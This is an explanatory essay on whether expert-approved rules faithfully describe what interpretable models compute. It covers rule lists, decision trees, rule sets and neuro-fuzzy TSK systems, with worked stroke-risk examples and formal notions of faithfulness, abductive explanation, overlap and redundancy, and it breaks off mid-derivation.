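# Do the rules experts endorse show what a transparent model computes?

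## Rule-based models and the difference between a sensible rule and a true description

A rule-based model is a set of IF-THEN statements used to make predictions. Given a patient, a loan application or a set of engine readings, the model bases its prediction on the statements whose conditions hold. In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, people wrote the statements by hand. Today a learning algorithm usually derives them from data, and researchers propose the resulting models for medicine, credit and criminal justice, where people want reasons for decisions. Neuro-fuzzy models are also rule-based. They are networks trained on data, and their parameters translate into rules with graded words such as "low" and "high".

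Because almost anyone can read such rules, developers often ask domain experts whether the rules make sense. A cardiologist who agrees that a previous stroke raises the risk of another has confirmed a claim about medicine, but not that the model makes its predictions that way. The cardiologist may have had no way to check this.

### Rules, trees, lists and sets

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, worked with the insurance records of 12,586 American patients who had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. About 14% of them had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. An algorithm searched through short lists of rules, drawing on 4,148 possible factors, and one of the lists it returned had seven lines:

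| Line | Condition | Stroke risk within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IF paralysis of one side of the body, and age over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | ELSE IF cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| 3 | ELSE IF transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | ELSE IF narrowed or blocked carotid artery, no infarction | 15.8% |
| 5 | ELSE IF altered state of consciousness, and age over 60 | 16.0% |
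| 6 | ELSE IF age 70 or under | 4.6% |
| 7 | ELSE | 8.7% |

In an IF-THEN rule, the IF part is the antecedent and the THEN part is the consequent, as in "IF the patient has had a mini-stroke THEN the risk is 23.8%". *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) represents a rule as a conjunction of conditions paired with an output. The rule "fires" on an input when the input meets every condition.

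A decision tree is a branching series of questions. For example, the first question might be whether the patient has had an earlier stroke. If so, the prediction is high risk. If not, the next question is whether the patient is over 75, and the prediction is medium risk if yes and low risk if no. Each path from the top of the tree to a prediction is one rule, and every patient follows exactly one path.

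The stroke model in the table is an ordered rule list. The first line whose condition holds gives the prediction, and the model skips the rest. Line 6 therefore covers fewer people than its wording suggests. Its 4.6% applies only to people aged 70 or under who match none of the first five lines. A 65-year-old with one side of the body paralysed gets 58.9% from line 1. A rule list is a decision tree that branches to one side only, and Letham and colleagues point out that any decision tree can be converted into a rule list.

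An unordered rule set has no ELSE between its rules, as in "IF earlier stroke THEN high risk; IF age under 50 THEN low risk." A 45-year-old who has had a stroke satisfies both rules, so the model needs a procedure for breaking ties. It also needs a default rule for patients who satisfy none of the rules.

All these conditions either hold or fail, whereas membership in a fuzzy set is a matter of degree. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) defines such a set by a membership function that assigns each object a grade between 0 and 1, so a patient of 60 might count as "old" to degree 0.2 and a patient of 80 to degree 0.9. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh gave 10 a grade of 0.2 and 100 a grade of 0.95, and called such a characterization "precise, albeit subjective". A fuzzy rule uses fuzzy sets in its conditions, such as "IF age is old AND blood pressure is high THEN stroke risk is high."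 The rule fires to a degree, called its firing strength, and a fuzzy model usually blends the consequents of several rules that fire at once.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, fidelity and justifiability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produces the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its readers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers on language models to distinguish the two, after finding that many papers confused them or did not specify which was meant.

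If an explanation can make predictions, as a rule can, its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model. Justifiability is how far a model respects constraints that people in the field already accept, for instance that the predicted risk should not fall when a patient has had more strokes. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) consider one model more justifiable than another if it violates fewer such constraints. They imagine a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. Anybody could apply this model, but it fits nothing known about weather.

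A rule can be justifiable and still fail to convince readers. Fürnkranz and colleagues give learned rules that predict which cities offer a high quality of living. One uses the number of records made in the city. The rule contradicts no known fact, since that number could well be correlated with quality of living, but readers rated it below a rule based on whether the city had hosted the Summer Olympics.

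A toy model shows how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. Suppose a hospital's model for patients with atrial fibrillation has only two inputs, whether the patient has had a stroke and the weekday on which a clerk opened the file. The model is a three-line rule list: IF earlier stroke THEN high risk; ELSE IF file opened on a Monday THEN high risk; ELSE low risk. A cardiologist is given four rules as proposed explanations of this model.

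| Rule offered as an explanation | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| IF earlier stroke THEN high risk | yes | yes |
| IF no earlier stroke AND file opened on a Monday THEN high risk | yes | no |
| IF age over 75 THEN high risk | no | yes |
| IF surname begins with a vowel THEN high risk | no | no |

A cardiologist who crosses out the rules that make no medical sense will delete the Monday rule, which exactly describes one line of the model, and keep the age rule, which matches no part of the model.

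Measuring fidelity would not necessarily reveal the mistake. Suppose the model rates 30 of 100 patients as high risk. Because people who have had strokes tend to be older, 27 of those 30 are over 75, compared with 5 of the other 70. The age rule predicts high risk for patients over 75 and low risk for everyone else, so it agrees with the model on 27 + 65 = 92 patients, a fidelity of 92%. But age is not an input to the model, so changing a patient's recorded age from 80 to 50 would not change any output.

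### The case against asking people

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. They argue that if people understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation.

They also rule out "gold labels", which are explanations that people have written in advance as the correct answer. Annotators write down what a model ought to use. The toy model uses the weekday, which no annotator would write down, so a faithful explanation of it would be scored lower for being accurate. An explanation also has to account for the model's wrong predictions, and the right answer is a poor guide to why the model made them.

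Measuring whether people do their jobs better with an explanation also fails to show whether it describes the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what the model relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects the computation. The highlights are useful, but usefulness is a separate property from faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists it as "utility", alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

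The practical worry is that a reader will act on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and assumes the model based its prediction on that reason. They suggest that the worst case may be a reason that is convincing but false. This is plausible because an unconvincing reason would at least put the judge on guard.

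They extend the warning to models that people describe as "inherently interpretable". They write that this description is "a claim until proven otherwise" and that the explanations these models give should face the same tests as any others. Their evidence comes from attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes inside many language models. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on this. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes the broader point that many designs that promised interpretability turned out not to provide faithful explanations.

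Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They would therefore rather measure degrees of faithfulness, perhaps by task or by region of the input space, than label an explanation faithful or unfaithful. But this argument depends on the explanation being an approximation, and a printed rule list need not be one.

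### The case for models that are their own explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starts from the same weakness and draws the opposite conclusion. The usual way to explain a black box, a model too complicated or secret for people to follow, is to fit a second, simpler model to its outputs. If the second model matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the first. So the second model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, with no sign of which cases those are.

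Rudin also argues that an explanation model can closely match another model's outputs and still be wrong about how that model computes them. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history and have no explicit input for race. Because race correlates with both in the American data, an explanation model could predict their outputs fairly accurately with a rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, even though the models use no such rule. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders could not check this directly because the score's calculation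 is secret.

Rudin's alternative is a list of rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On that data it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A defendant or lawyer who has the list has the whole computation, with no second model that could diverge from it. In this sense, Rudin holds that interpretable models supply explanations faithful to what they compute.

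Jacovi and Goldberg had read this argument, and they cite it as the one not to take at face value.

### Who is in a position to check

Rudin's argument is the stronger one for short rule lists. Jacovi and Goldberg excluded people because readers do not understand the model, but readers can understand seven lines on a card. A nurse with the stroke list and a patient's record can work out the percentage by hand and compare it with the number on the screen. The nurse's opinion of the rules does not affect the result of this test. Fürnkranz and colleagues similarly define comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases.

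Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defines two criteria that mark the limits of understanding a model by reading it. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning on its own. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these criteria, and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

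An expert who sees rules one at a time has, at best, a decomposable model. Suppose a cardiologist sees only line 6 of the stroke list, "IF age is 70 or under THEN stroke risk is 4.6%." The rule looks reasonable, and the cardiologist might well approve it. But the model gives some patients of that age a risk of 58.9%. To discover that, the cardiologist would need to see the other lines and their order, so approving all seven rules one by one would not reveal it.

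Length has the same effect as missing lines. Lipton denies that rule systems and decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a long enough list or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) go further and argue that even trees, lists and sets need explanations if the reader wants the smallest collection of facts that was enough for the prediction. Following a list down to the line that fires is easy, but working out which of the patient's characteristics mattered can be much harder, so a model that serves as its own explanation may not provide a concise one.

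Jacovi and Goldberg's suspicion is justified when the printed rules are not what the software runs. Letham and colleagues disclose an example in the stroke study. Besides the single list, they built a classifier that averages predictions over all the lists their algorithm had sampled. It ranked patients by risk slightly better, scoring 0.775 against 0.756 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They state that this classifier is no longer interpretable, and suggest showing users several individual lists as example explanations. The seven lines in the table would then approximate the model, whereas before they were the model. The page would look the same, and a cardiologist would presumably judge it the same way. The nurse's hand calculation would reveal the change, because the averaged percentages would generally not match the seven on the card.

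*Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis, 2026) describes a neural network that predicts faults in ship engines and ends in a fuzzy layer. The rules in that layer operate on unnamed features that the network has constructed. The readable rules, of the form "IF this reading is low AND that one is high", come from a separate fuzzy decision tree. For each prediction, the system collects similar cases, records what the network predicts for them, and fits a small tree to those predictions. "The model's rules" could therefore mean either the rules in the fuzzy layer or the rules in the tree.

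Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested their explanations on artificial data in which they had chosen the three features that mattered. The features in the tree's rules matched the chosen ones with average agreement above 90%. This is useful evidence about which features the rules mention, but it is little evidence that the rules' thresholds and combinations follow the network's. The test also compared the rules with the formula behind the data, which a network can approximate without copying.

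When a model is too large to calculate by hand, checking whether an explanation is faithful requires a test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness in its own kind of model. The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and the alterations must be of a kind that training prepared the model for. Researchers have not yet agreed on a measure of faithfulness. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), existing measures differ in which comparisons they make, which model response they count as favourable, and how they combine the results into one score.

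### Three questions about one rule

When an expert says that a rule "makes sense", the answer could be to any of three questions, and each calls for different evidence.

Whether the rule matches what the model computes is a question of arithmetic, and we can answer it by running the model, by hand or by machine. In the toy example, the Monday rule matches and the age rule does not, regardless of what a cardiologist thinks of them.

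The words in a rule may not match the quantities in the model. Line 5 of the stroke list mentions an altered state of consciousness, and a doctor may take this to mean that the patient is confused now. In the model, the condition counts as present if it appears anywhere in the patient's insurance data before the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. Fuzzy terms leave more room for misunderstanding. In the ship-engine system, 780 degrees falls within the ranges for "low", "medium" and "high" compressor temperature.

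The question about the world is whether the pattern holds outside the model and its training data. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and notes that a variable's importance in a purely predictive model does not show that it causes anything. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency, and either weight would correctly describe its own model's arithmetic.

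Medical training prepares a cardiologist to answer the world question and, to some extent, the wording question. Suppose the toy hospital's clerks open the files of its sickest patients on Mondays, because the specialist clinic meets that day. A file opened on a Monday then predicts a stroke in the hospital's records, until the clinic moves to Thursday. A cardiologist who rejects the Monday rule is right about strokes, but would be wrong to infer that the model doesn't use the rule.

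## When a single rule explains a prediction in trees, rule lists and rule sets

A rule can match one line of a model exactly and still not explain a prediction, because other lines may affect the output too. For instance, the toy hospital's Monday line has no effect on a patient who has had a stroke. How much a single rule explains depends on how the model gets from its rules to one output.

### From matching rules to one output

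In a decision tree, meeting all the conditions on a path is enough to get its output. If a path runs "earlier stroke, over 75, high risk", the model rates every patient over 75 with an earlier stroke as high risk. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, express this as a formula that holds for every path in a tree. Each patient follows only one path, so no other path can change the output. But a path alone does not show whether all its conditions mattered. The model may also give "high risk" to younger patients with an earlier stroke, in which case age made no difference.

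A line from a rule list, read alone, leaves out the fact that every line above it failed.

A single rule from an unordered set doesn't show which conflicting rules, if any, also match the patient, or how the model chooses between them, such as by a vote.

A boosted ensemble is a collection of rules or small trees that an algorithm adds one at a time, each to correct errors left by the earlier ones. Every matching rule contributes a score, and the model bases its prediction on the total. Suppose a patient matches three rules: earlier stroke (+0.9), age under 50 (−0.5) and normal blood pressure (−0.6). The total is −0.2, and the model predicts low risk for any total below zero. Someone who read only the stroke rule would wrongly expect a prediction of high risk.

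### Which facts were enough

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use the term "abductive explanation" for a minimal set of a patient's feature values that guarantees the model's output, whatever the patient's other values are. The set is minimal in the sense that removing any value from it would lose the guarantee.

In symbols, let κ be the model, v the patient's record and c the output κ(v). A set X of features is sufficient if the following holds for every possible record x:

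if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set of features X is an abductive explanation if fixing their values guarantees the prediction and no smaller subset of X does. Fixing extra features never breaks the guarantee, so we can check that X is minimal just by trying to drop its features one at a time. The same prediction can have several abductive explanations, and some may be longer than others.

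The seven-line stroke list shows how much an abductive explanation can differ from the printed rule. A 50-year-old with none of the listed conditions reaches line 6, "IF age is 70 or under", and gets a risk of 4.6%. Being 50 does not guarantee that risk, because a 50-year-old who has had a mini-stroke gets 23.8%. If every combination of features is possible, the abductive explanation that guarantees it has four parts: the patient is 50, and has no cerebrovascular disorder, no mini-stroke and no narrowed carotid artery. Paralysis and altered consciousness do not matter, because the lines that mention them apply only to people over 60.

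They do matter for a 65-year-old with the same medical history. The same line fires and the output is the same, but the explanation now has six parts.

Requiring exactly the same output may be too strict when outputs are numbers. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) counts two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the 65-year-old's age is no longer part of the explanation, because the five absent conditions are enough to keep the output at either 4.6% or 8.7%, depending on age. So the reason given for a prediction depends partly on the chosen tolerance.

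### Checking a small rule set by hand

Suppose a hospital has this unordered rule set:

| Rule | Conditions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier stroke AND age over 60 | High risk |
| 2 | Earlier stroke AND age under 70 | High risk |
| 3 | Takes warfarin AND takes a blood thinner AND has normal blood pressure | Low risk |
| Default | No other rule matches | Medium risk |

Siala and colleagues turn questions about such a set into satisfiability problems. A logical formula is satisfiable if some combination of values makes it true, and a SAT solver either finds such a combination or proves that none exists. The checks also use background knowledge, B, to rule out impossible records. Here B includes the usual ordering of ages and the fact that warfarin is a blood thinner.

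Negative overlap means that two rules with different outputs can both apply to the same input. If Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the conditions of the two rules, they overlap exactly when B AND Lᵢ AND Lⱼ is satisfiable. Rules 1 and 3 overlap negatively because a 65-year-old with an earlier stroke, normal blood pressure and a warfarin prescription matches both, and one rule gives "high" while the other gives "low". Rules 2 and 3 conflict over the same patient. Rules 1 and 2 also overlap, but they give the same output, so this doesn't harm the prediction.

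Adding "no earlier stroke" to rule 3 removes both conflicts. No patient can now satisfy rule 3 together with either of the others.

The set still contains unnecessary conditions. A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the other conditions in its own rule. To test a condition l in rule i, the solver searches for a record that satisfies B and the rest of Lᵢ but not l. If there is none, l is locally redundant. In rule 3, "takes a blood thinner" is locally redundant because every patient who takes warfarin takes a blood thinner.

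A condition is globally redundant if it does not follow from the rest of its rule, but other rules with the same output already cover every patient it excludes. To test a condition, a solver negates it, keeps the rest of the rule, and searches for a patient who fits this altered rule but no other rule with that output. For "age over 60" in rule 1, that patient would have had an earlier stroke, be aged 60 or under, and not match rule 2. No such patient exists, because anyone aged 60 or under is also under 70. The age condition can therefore be removed, leaving "IF earlier stroke THEN high risk".

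Rule 2 is now redundant as a whole, since rule 1 covers all its patients. After deleting it, the hospital has two rules and a default:

- IF earlier stroke THEN high risk.
- IF no earlier stroke AND takes warfarin AND has normal blood pressure THEN low risk.
- Otherwise, medium risk.

Siala and colleagues prove two results that apply to this repaired set. They state both for conditions that give a feature a particular value, such as "earlier stroke = yes". The first is that if a rule fires and no rule with a different output can overlap with it, its conditions guarantee the prediction, because any other rule that fires at the same time must have the same output.

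The second result is that a rule's conditions form an abductive explanation if the set has no negative overlap and none of those conditions is redundant. If someone could drop a condition and keep the guarantee, deleting it from the rule would leave the model unchanged, so it would be redundant, contrary to the assumption. In the repaired set, a cardiologist can therefore read the second rule as a complete and minimal reason for "low risk". Dropping "no earlier stroke" would allow a high output, and dropping either of the other conditions would allow a medium one.

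If the default were "low risk" instead of "medium risk", every patient without an earlier stroke would get "low", regardless of warfarin use or blood pressure. A redundancy check that compared only the written rules would miss this, so the check should include the default too.

The absence of negative overlap is enough for a guarantee, but it isn't always necessary. If a tie-breaking procedure always favours the same rule, that rule guarantees its output despite the conflict. The expert would need to see the procedure as well as the rules to know this.

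### Overlap and redundancy in learned models

Siala and colleagues trained models with four widely available tools to see how often learning software produces such problems. Orange, a data-mining toolkit, learned unordered rule sets, and Boomer learned boosted ensembles of rules. Scikit-learn, a Python library, built decision trees one split at a time, while software from the company Interpretable AI searched for optimal trees.

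The datasets for all the tools except Boomer came from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers tuned the settings, trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. Boomer ran on its own standard datasets with mostly default settings and a limit of 100 rules. Before analysing each model, the researchers removed duplicate rules and rules that could never fire. They allowed one hour per model for the checks.

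In the Orange rule sets, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped, compared with 99% in the Boomer ensembles. The average Orange set had 175 rules, so a rule that an expert approved would usually have many others that could apply to the same case and predict something different.

These percentages describe pairs of rules, not the share of patients for whom the rules conflict. They may also include pairs that overlap only for people who could not exist. The background knowledge in the experiments covered only consistency within a feature, for instance that a length cannot be both 17 and over 30. It did not include facts linking different features, such as that an unemployed person has no large salary.

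Checking only the people in the dataset, by contrast, can miss conflicts that a new patient could trigger. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out this problem in an earlier method for learning rule sets, which defined overlap this way. As of 2023, they knew of no rigorous method that guaranteed a rule set would give exactly one output for every possible input.

Boosting works by combining many overlapping rules, and Siala and colleagues say they expected the Boomer figure. The average ensemble had 97 rules with 49 different outputs. Since the model adds these outputs together, some of the "conflicts" are presumably between rules that add different amounts in the same direction. Either way, a single rule does not determine the total. The same study also found conflicts among the rules produced by Anchor, a program that explains models after training.

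Trees have no negative overlap, since each patient follows one path, but many of them have redundant conditions. The study's tables include timed-out models in the totals but leave them out of the results. Subtracting the timeouts gives these counts:

| Models | Trained | Finished | With local redundancy | With global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scikit-learn classification trees | 196 | 175 | 123 | 175 |
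| Optimal classification trees | 177 | 177 | 82 | 135 |
| Scikit-learn regression trees | 28 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Optimal regression trees | 28 | 28 | 25 | 2 |
| Orange rule sets | 127 | 115 | 1 | 13 |
| Boomer ensembles | 180 | 164 | 6 | 20 |

Every scikit-learn classification tree that finished had at least one globally redundant condition, and on average 33% of the conditions in these trees were globally redundant. Among the optimal classification trees that had any globally redundant conditions, the average was 10%. Regression trees had almost no global redundancy, because it requires two paths with exactly the same output, and two paths in a regression tree seldom predict the same number.

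The background knowledge in these experiments linked only conditions on the same feature, so a condition could be locally redundant only if the rule tested that feature more than once. For example, a path might test whether a patient is over 40 and later whether the same patient is over 60, which makes the first condition unnecessary in the printed rule. Software could merge such conditions before showing the rule.

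Siala and colleagues suggest that optimizing trees tends to reduce redundancy. The optimal classification trees were less redundant than the scikit-learn trees, but they were also smaller, averaging 17 paths against 35. The researchers let the scikit-learn trees grow deeper, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from optimization and how much from size.

### Why some tree paths must be too long

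Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that better training cannot always remove redundancy from a tree. Their proof uses a simple function, which can be illustrated by a model that should predict high risk whenever a patient has at least one of ten warning signs.

Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" guarantees "high risk", so that branch ends there. A "no" leaves the same problem with nine signs. The tree is therefore a chain of ten questions, whatever order the learning algorithm chooses. A patient who has only the last sign in the chain follows a path with ten conditions, nine signs absent and one present. The last sign alone guarantees the prediction, so the abductive explanation contains only that sign.

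With m signs, the longest path to "high risk" has m conditions while the explanation still has one, so redundancy can grow without limit. The proof assumes that the tree is correct for every possible input and that no path includes a test whose result earlier tests already determine. A better learning algorithm would not avoid the redundancy, since every tree that meets these requirements contains such a path.

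An unordered rule set can represent the same model with ten short rules ("IF sign 1 THEN high risk" and so on) and a default of "low risk". A patient with several signs matches several rules, all of which predict high risk. A tree prevents conflicts by sending each patient down only one path, but the conditions it adds to separate the paths can be redundant.

Izza and colleagues looked for redundant paths in trees that two programs learned from 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI and 46.9% in trees from an older program, ITI. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, and all of them had at least one redundant path.

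Small, carefully optimized trees can also test more features than a prediction needs. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) shows that six of the eight paths in an optimal tree for noughts and crosses contain unnecessary features. One path tests five features, but two are enough to determine the output. With those two fixed, the tree gives the same output for all eight combinations of the other three.

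Software can fix this quickly for trees. An algorithm by Izza and colleagues drops a condition from a path, then checks whether a patient who meets the remaining conditions could reach a different output. If so, it restores the condition. Otherwise it leaves the condition out and tries the next. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI models. The resulting explanation is minimal, meaning that no other condition can be removed, but trying the conditions in a different order might have produced a shorter one. Finding the shortest possible explanation is computationally hard.

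### Why rule lists are harder

In a tree, a path may contain too much, but it never contains too little to guarantee the prediction. A line from a rule list can have both faults at once. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example that begins with these four lines, here with letters for the features:

1. IF A and C THEN yes.
2. ELSE IF B and D and E THEN no.
3. ELSE IF not A and C THEN yes.
4. ELSE IF D and E THEN no.

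If an input has B, D and E but not A or C, line 2 fires and the output is "no". These three features do not guarantee "no", though a reader might give them as the reason. If A and C were also present, line 1 would fire first and the output would be "yes".

Adding "C is absent" blocks line 1 and provides the guarantee. It also blocks line 3, so B is unnecessary, because without B the input would pass to line 4 and still get "no". The abductive explanation is therefore that C is absent and D and E are present. Line 2 includes B and doesn't mention C, so an expert who judged line 2 alone would be assessing the wrong set of facts.

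Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe how to find a correct reason for a prediction by hand. The reader takes the conditions of the line that fired, then goes through each earlier line with a different output and adds the first of its conditions that the input fails to meet. The resulting conditions always guarantee the output, but there are often more of them than necessary. When they tested the method on lists from CN2, a well-known rule-learning algorithm, about half the conditions in the average explanation were unnecessary for some datasets. They conjecture that for any fixed manual method, someone could construct a list for which it gives redundant explanations.

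Finding an abductive explanation for a rule list is computationally hard in general. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also prove that a seemingly simpler problem, deciding whether any change to the input would change the output, is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, finding values that satisfy every clause in a set, into a rule list. The list has an extra input, z, and always returns 0 when z is off. When z is on, the list has one line per clause that returns 0 if the input violates that clause, and a final line that returns 1. Starting from an input with z off, the output can change to 1 exactly when some set of values satisfies every clause. Anyone who could always tell whether the output can change could therefore tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

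This result concerns the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that people often mistake such results for evidence that a problem is intractable in practice, even though modern solvers handle many large examples well. In experiments by Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, checking an explanation for redundancy took a small fraction of a second. The practical difficulty is for an expert who is asked to work from the printed list without software, because they have no comparable shortcut.

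### Whether redundancy matters

A redundant path in a tree is still a correct reason for the prediction, because anyone who meets all its conditions will get the stated output. Marques-Silva accepts this but rejects the objection that redundancy is harmless in small trees. He argues that if unnecessary conditions were acceptable, the patient's entire record would also be an acceptable explanation. He adds that unnecessary conditions draw attention to irrelevant features, and that people can keep only a few concepts in mind at once.

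The comparison with the entire record shows that length matters at some point, but it does not show that one or two extra conditions do any harm. The results also do not refute Rudin's case for short printed models, since a reader who has the whole tree still has the whole computation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use a stricter standard and call a model comprehensible only if a person can find a sufficient and minimal reason by inspection. A model can fail this standard even if a nurse can calculate every output correctly.

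A full path and an abductive explanation also describe different things. In the tree with ten warning signs, the software checks for the nine absent signs before it reaches the tenth. The full path accurately records these checks, while the abductive explanation gives only the fact that was enough to fix the output.

Experts who review rules can easily confuse the two. A cardiologist who sees the ten-condition path may object that the absence of nine warning signs should not raise a patient's risk. The objection would be mistaken, because the model does not treat their absence as a danger. Redundant conditions can also lead experts to approve a rule when they shouldn't. In the original hospital rule set, "IF earlier stroke AND age over 60 THEN high risk" sounds sensible partly because older people do have more strokes. Yet once the conflicts with rule 3 are gone, the model predicts "high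 risk" for every patient with an earlier stroke, whatever their age.

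## How a neuro-fuzzy model combines its rules

A neuro-fuzzy model usually takes a weighted average of several rules' predictions, whereas a rule list applies a single rule to each patient. The average can behave differently from every rule in it. An expert may therefore object to the rules of a model that predicts sensibly, or approve rules that have almost no effect on the predictions.

### One patient through the network

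The standard neuro-fuzzy design is the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, which Jang (1993) presented in *ANFIS*. It represents a fuzzy rule base as a network, so neural network training methods can adjust the rules. These are usually Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) rules, in which each consequent is a number or a linear formula instead of a phrase such as "risk is high".

Suppose a hospital's model predicts stroke risk, in percent, from age and systolic blood pressure. It has two rules:

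- Rule 1: IF age is old AND pressure is high THEN risk = 0.2 × age + 0.1 × pressure − 8.
- Rule 2: IF age is middle AND pressure is normal THEN risk = 0.05 × age + 0.02 × pressure − 1.3.

Each word in the antecedents stands for a bell-shaped membership function, μ(x) = exp(−(x − c)² / 2σ²). Membership is 1 at the centre c and falls more slowly the larger the width σ is. "Old" has its centre at 80 and "middle" at 50, both with a width of 10. "High" has its centre at 160 and "normal" at 120, both with a width of 20.

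Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, describe the calculation as five layers. For a patient aged 70 with a pressure of 140, they work out as follows:

| Layer | Calculation | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Membership | μ(age) and μ(pressure) | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.14 and 0.61 |
| 2. Firing strength | f = μ(age) × μ(pressure) | 0.37 | 0.08 |
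| 3. Normalization | w = f / (f₁ + f₂) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 4. Weighted consequent | w × risk | 0.82 × 20% = 16.4% | 0.18 × 5% = 0.9% |
| 5. Output | sum over the rules | 17.3% | |

The same formulas apply with more rules and inputs. The firing strength fₖ of rule k is the product of all its memberships, and the rule's weight is wₖ = fₖ / Σf. The output is y = Σ wₖyₖ, where yₖ is the result of rule k's own formula.

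The two rules, the four curves and the averaging procedure together describe this model faithfully, because anyone with a calculator can use them to repeat these steps. Neither rule is a faithful description alone, since the rules give 20% and 5% while the model's answer is 17.3%.

Normalization makes each rule's weight depend on how strongly it fires relative to the other rules. A 20-year-old with a pressure of 90 is neither middle-aged nor old, and rule 2 fires with a strength of only 0.004. But rule 1's strength is about a hundred million times smaller, so rule 2 gets nearly all the weight and sets the patient's risk at 1.5%. Someone who read "IF age is middle" would not expect rule 2 to determine a 20-year-old's risk.

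Training alternates between two passes. In the forward pass, the algorithm holds the membership functions fixed and uses least squares to find the consequent coefficients that minimize the squared error. In the backward pass, it holds the consequents fixed and adjusts the membership functions in small steps that reduce the error. The developer can start from rules that experts have written, which Jang and Sun, in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, count as an advantage over ordinary neural networks. After training, such a rule may have the same wording but different membership functions and coefficients.

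### Two rule bases, one function

Let x be the dose of a drug, from 0 to 10 mg, and y the change in a patient's blood pressure. A dose is "low" to the degree 1 − x/10 and "high" to the degree x/10. These always add up to 1, so normalization leaves them unchanged. Here are two possible rule bases:

| | IF dose is low | IF dose is high |
|---|---|---|
| Rule base A | y = x | y = x − 15 |
| Rule base B | y = −0.5x | y = −0.5x |

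B obviously computes −0.5x. So does A:

y = (1 − x/10) · x + (x/10) · (x − 15) = x − 1.5x = −0.5x.

At 4 mg, for instance, A gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−11) = −2, and B also gives −2.

A pharmacologist who knows that the drug lowers blood pressure would presumably approve B. In both rules of A, each extra milligram raises the pressure by one unit, so the pharmacologist would probably reject them. Yet the two models make the same prediction at every dose.

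The slope of a TSK model explains how this is possible. Zhou and Gan (2008), in *Extracting Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Rules with Interpretable Submodels via Regularization of Linguistic Modifiers*, split it into two parts. For one input, where aᵢ is the slope of rule i's formula,

dy/dx = Σ wᵢaᵢ + Σ yᵢ · dwᵢ/dx.

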